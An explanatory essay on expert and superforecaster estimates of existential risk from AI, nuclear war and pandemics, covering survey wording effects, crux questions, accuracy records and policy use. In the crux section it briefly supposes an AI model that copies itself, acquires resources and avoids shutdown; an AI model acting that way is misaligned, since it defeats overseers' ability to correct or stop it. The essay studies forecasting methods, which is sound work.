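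The groups agreed on the risk in the last row, which counts against explaining the other rows by a tendency among experts to inflate every small probability. Karger points out that this risk has the best base rate.

Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how deadly they expected each kind of catastrophe to be. It implies that about one in five or six AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. AI experts also considered an AI catastrophe (12%) more likely than extinction from AI (3%), whereas respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey gave the same median for a billion deaths from AI as for extinction.

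The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Toby Ord ranked the two risks the other way round in *The Precipice* (2020), estimating that engineered pandemics were about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. That category is broader than extinction, but the difference in definition alone seems unlikely to reverse the order.

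### How far individuals differed

Some superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Among the others, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

With answers like these, the headline figure depends largely on whether it is a median or an average. A single superforecaster who answered 50% would add 0.57 percentage points to the average of 88 people, which is more than the group's median. The median is fairly stable. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median is only about twice the lower end.

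People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Critics saw this as a sign that the answers measure general optimism or pessimism. Karger replied that the risks themselves may be connected. Better AI could make it easier to build a biological weapon, and someone who thinks governments handle one emergency badly has reason to expect the same in others. He conceded that the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a nuclear expert's high estimate of nuclear risk may partly reflect a general view of the world, not just knowledge of nuclear weapons.

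Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts (a measure called intersubjective accuracy) gave lower probabilities for every catastrophe and every kind of extinction. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. This could mean that better judges see less danger, or only that people often assume others think as they do. That assumption would be enough to produce the pattern, because most participants gave low estimates and anyone who shared their view would score well by expecting others to agree.

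### Who took part

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. They were willing to give four months to a forecasting project, and many heard of it through the organisers' professional networks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard existential risk as a priority. The experts' ties to the movement probably affected their medians.

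One reader of the institute's announcement suspected a subtler bias. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but it is unusual for a working scientist to spend a summer on one. The scientists who agree to take part may therefore be more open than their peers to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

Karger gave two reasons why selection might have had the opposite effect. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined his invitation because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, so those who accepted may be more worried than superforecasters in general. He was also reassured that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier studies, but this is weak reassurance because surveys such as the Oxford one drew on volunteers with much the same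 interests.

He agrees that a better study would start from a defined population. AI Impacts, a research group, does this by inviting people who have published computer science papers, though only some reply.

In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the final medians. He argues that those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, and that those who left would probably not have changed theirs much either. This is plausible for most questions, but less so for the one on which the experts' median changed most.

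### Few minds changed

In the private first stage, AI experts gave a median probability of 6% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they were not, because participants had argued in teams for months. Karger also thinks that growing public attention to AI safety may have reassured some experts, in which case they lowered their forecasts because of the news rather than their teammates' arguments.

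Forecasters updated their estimates less than the organisers had hoped. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the organisers recall thinking that argument would lead forecasters to update.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what would follow. Experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and superforecasters' was 2060. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the written arguments, participants who were worried about AI doubted that developers could make AI systems share human values, and expected people to deploy the systems anyway. Sceptics expected progress to slow and regulation to work.

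In theory, discussion should eliminate this kind of disagreement. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same prior beliefs must assign identical probabilities if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. It adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

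Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, drop the assumption of ideal rationality. They suggest that participants had limited reasoning ability and looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before anyone could prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These believers also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

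The second finding does suggest a blind spot, but the first can be explained equally well without bias. Someone who expects slow growth at first and explosive growth later will agree with a sceptic about the next two years and disagree about the century. Karger makes a similar point in the interview, saying that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, as one would expect if they differed mainly about later decades.

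Several participants blamed the format. One wrote under the institute's announcement that they had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for comments and forgotten the details by then. Another wanted video calls instead of comment threads. Karger, who read the discussions as an administrator, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing". In one exchange, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion is not evidence, and they made no further progress. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

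### Twenty-two people and one question

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that complaint in April and May 2023 with a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They held discussions in writing and on video calls.

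The concerned and sceptical groups forecast the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

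Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their continued disagreement. It is also not unusual for opponents to fail to convert each other in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had joined such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars also had new experimental results to consider, while the forecasters had mostly arguments.

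The organisers then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. Participants stated how likely each event was and what they would believe if it did or did not happen. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the weighted average of those two later beliefs. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant at 25% thinks a reassuring event 20% likely. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not:

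0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If both sides give the event the same probability, neither can expect its view to change on average, so the expected gap between them cannot shrink. A good crux is an event whose probability they disagree about and whose outcome would change their views.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave this roughly a 1% chance, but if it happened they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

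Several answers supporting the same conclusion might change people's minds more than a single answer would. The project could not measure this because 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers. Karger also says that nobody knows how well people predict their own changes of mind.

The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. These outcomes included the death of half of humanity and a collapse in human wellbeing, so some of the agreement comes from counting milder disasters. Timing seems to matter too, since a constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would give about 2.7% by 2100, over twenty times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe by then. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would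 outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

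## How wording, thresholds and past accuracy bear on the estimates

### One sample, two sets of answers

At the end of the tournament, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI. In the survey of the public, two sets of answers from the same sample differed by a factor of more than half a million.

The organisers recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them to estimate risks as percentages. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from this sample first saw ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction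 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. In a population of 8 billion, 5% corresponds to an expected 400 million deaths, and 1 in 15 million to about 530.

The likely explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to give answers close to whatever numbers are in view. Examples of very rare events can lower people's answers, while a request for a percentage can raise them by suggesting a number between 1 and 99, even to someone who only wants to say "possible but very unlikely". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

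The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Separating their effects would take four versions of the survey, asking for percentages or odds, each with and without examples. Some respondents may also have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high.

In a later test, the organisers removed the smallest reference probabilities, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or may be using the lowest number to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, they were expressing a verbal judgement as a number, and the same could be true of many of the original 5% answers.

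The public's low second estimate of extinction risk isn't credible either. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 0.004% chance (1 in 25,000) of extinction from non-human causes such as asteroids, the risk with the best base rate. The public's estimate for all causes together is 600 times lower.

### Would experts move as far?

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried giving reference probabilities to experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably shift less than the public's did, because many experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. The superforecasters' medians for individual causes of extinction were well below 1%, so they did not treat 1% as the smallest number available. The AI experts' answers give less reassurance on this point, since nearly all were 1 in 1,000 or higher.

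But a much smaller effect would still matter. The public's median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. If the superforecasters' median fell by a factor of 750, a thousandth as much, their 1% would become 1 in 75,000.

Reference probabilities can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. Because the frequencies are already known, researchers can use such questions to test a method without waiting for rare events. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment that did this. In forecasts from a few hundred people so far, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether the result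 would hold up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, published after mid-2025, still lists better methods for low probabilities as future work.

A method that works for estimating deaths from bee stings may not work for extinction, which has no base rate. Karger proposes approaching the harder cases in steps, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. Past data help with that question, but less than with forecasting next year's deaths.

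The effect of other wording changes is hard to separate from the effect of who was asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the 2023 survey question to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5%. They put it to the audience of a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. Only one range lay below 5%, so someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%.

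The median answer of 89 respondents was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range after about an hour of talk and discussion. Kestin and Soares list the self-selected audience, the added assumption, the use of ranges and the years between the surveys as likely reasons for the gap with the researchers, but they cannot determine from their data how much each contributed.

### Lower thresholds and nearer dates

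The same group's estimates can vary widely with the threshold. Superforecasters in the tournament judged an engineered pathogen 400 times more likely to kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 (4%) than to cause extinction by then (0.01%).

The 4% figure appears in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), where the economist Matt Clancy also converts the pandemic forecasts to yearly rates. Experts gave the same event a 1.22% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That works out at 0.18% a year until 2030, 0.35% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% a year after that. They apparently expected a few dangerous decades followed by a safer half-century, which their 2100 figure alone would not show. Superforecasters' yearly rates stayed between 0.04% and 0.06% throughout.

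For nuclear war, the institute worked with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that tries to reduce nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. They required experts to have at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They also asked possible participants to nominate two people who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree, which should have reduced the tournament's selection problem. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

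The median estimate was 5% among the 110 experts, 1% among the 41 superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. Converted to yearly rates, experts' medians generally fall as the threshold rises:

| Event | Experts asked | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11, in 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
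| A nuclear attack within 10 years | 79, in 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| More than 10 million dead by 2045 | 110, in 2024 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead by 2050 | 12, in 2022 | 3.4% | 0.12% |

Superforecasters don't fit this pattern. Their median in the tournament was 1.825% for a nuclear war that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. At a constant rate, this implies about 1.3% for the period from 2024 to 2045. Yet the 2024 superforecasters gave only a 1% chance to a war with an eightieth of the death toll. One person could not consistently hold both views, but the two panels included different people and met almost two years apart. These differences more than offset the effect of the lower threshold. The tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and by 2024 the war had gone on for two years without nuclear use, which may help explain the lower estimate.

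In the nuclear study, 50 of 151 participants gave at least one answer that was incoherent or contradicted their written reasoning. Some gave a risk of catastrophe that was lower than their overall estimate both if an event happened and if it did not. Williams and colleagues dropped these answers, which made up less than 5% of the total.

### A biological forecast overtaken by events

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used a much lower threshold and a single year. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% when they assumed that a large language model could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The general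 forecasters answered similarly.

Most participants expected no model to reach that level until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. So by their own account, the experts should have moved their estimate to about 1.5%.

The fivefold increase that experts had predicted did not appear in a later panel. After August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put a similar question about 2028 to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage. This makes it doubtful that the earlier experts would have raised their estimates as they predicted,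 but the panelists were not necessarily the same people, and some may not have heard of the test result.

### Accuracy so far

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, even when the experts were judged only on their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which is small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, with a score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

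Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals, and weak evidence suggests they beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions suited the formulas because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and a formula that predicts no disaster does well until one happens.

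Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
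| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' greater accuracy on AI progress does not establish that their extinction estimates are also more accurate. They expected faster change in green technology too, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may understand AI better, or they may expect rapid progress in every technology and have been right about AI. The four AI results also reflect the same general trend, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be.

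Forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A randomly chosen group could use language models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The median forecast in Parry and colleagues' study was that 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the internet-only group would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

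Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. The groups were so small that this ordering could be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to what newer ones can do. But it shows why a high score on a written test may not translate into practical help, which makes the underestimated benchmark results weaker evidence of danger.

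Learning the result barely changed the forecasts for a large outbreak in 2028. Among the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of each risk by 2100. This is partly to be expected, because so few questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and these hardly touch on how a catastrophe might unfold. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and experts 9%.

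### The arithmetic of rare events

More resolved questions will help only slowly with small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives it 1 in a million. If it does not happen, their Brier scores are

0.001² = 0.000001 and 0.000001² = 0.000000000001.

The two forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand, but their scores differ by only a millionth of a point. By comparison, forecasts of 10% and 20% would score 0.01 and 0.04.

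To tell the two forecasters apart, we need to see some of these events happen. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent questions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one is under 4% with 38 independent questions and reaches 95% with about 3,000. At a true rate of 1 in a million, that chance would be only 0.3% even with 3,000 questions, so a set that large could distinguish between the two rates. But no one can write 3,000 independent questions about the end of civilisation. The epidemic question for 2028 will resolve on time, but if no such epidemic occurs, the result will be consistent with forecasts of both 0.3% and 0.003%.

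The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities after a rare event has happened. A forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 scores 0.998, and one who said 1 in a million scores 0.999998. A logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, separates them better. If the event happens, the penalty is −ln *p*, or 6.9 points for the 1 in 1,000 forecast and 13.8 for the 1 in a million forecast. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty, which would apply to the superforecasters who gave extinction from AI no chance. Until an event happens, though, the logarithmic scores for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million differ by only a thousandth of a point per question.

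### Should governments use the numbers?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with a base rate or a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, but neither exists for extinction from AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good anyone's judgement is about unique or very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government needs reasons people cannot reasonably reject before it restricts their freedom, and that a survey median does not meet that standard. They would prefer policies that make sense across the range of estimates.

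Karger defends forecasting, though not in response to the essay, by arguing that officials rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. Anyone who holds a hearing on extinction from AI, for example, has already assumed that the risk is big enough to matter. He says published forecasts let people say where they disagree, and compares them with the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s.

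Vague words have also misled governments. Williams and colleagues recall that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good.

Karger is right that a decision implies a forecast, but this does not show that a survey median is a good forecast. Economists find out within months how far off an inflation forecast was. The public's two answers on extinction show how much an estimate can depend on the form of the question, and we will not be able to use an outcome to decide which form is better.

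The essay's argument also has a gap, because unreliable probabilities can't justify inaction either. A government that leaves AI alone is still acting on a guess about the risk. Policies that are cheap or have other benefits avoid this problem if they make sense at every estimate. But some policies are expensive and worthwhile only if the risk is high, and an official has to form some view of the probability to decide on those.

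The nuclear study allows a test of how much precision a decision needs. Its participants considered a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of getting it from 15% to 25%, and that it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%. Superforecasters thought the money would raise the chance from 10% to 18%, and that the network would cut the risk by 15%. The reduction in the probability of catastrophe is then roughly

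experts: 0.10 × 0.25 × 5% = 0.125 percentage points

superforecasters: 0.08 × 0.15 × 1% = 0.012 percentage points.

If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the minimum in the question, the money saves an expected 12,500 lives on the experts' figures, at about $40,000 per life, and 1,200 on the superforecasters', at about $420,000 per life. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, but a government willing to spend $1 million to prevent a death would fund the network in both cases, despite the tenfold disagreement. An error as large as the one in the public survey would change the decision, because dividing the experts' 5% by 750,000 raises the cost to about $30 billion per life.

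The results of Clancy's analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' pandemic forecasts or the experts'. In such cases, Karger advises being less confident in the conclusion and checking whether a policy still looks good under both sets of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach.
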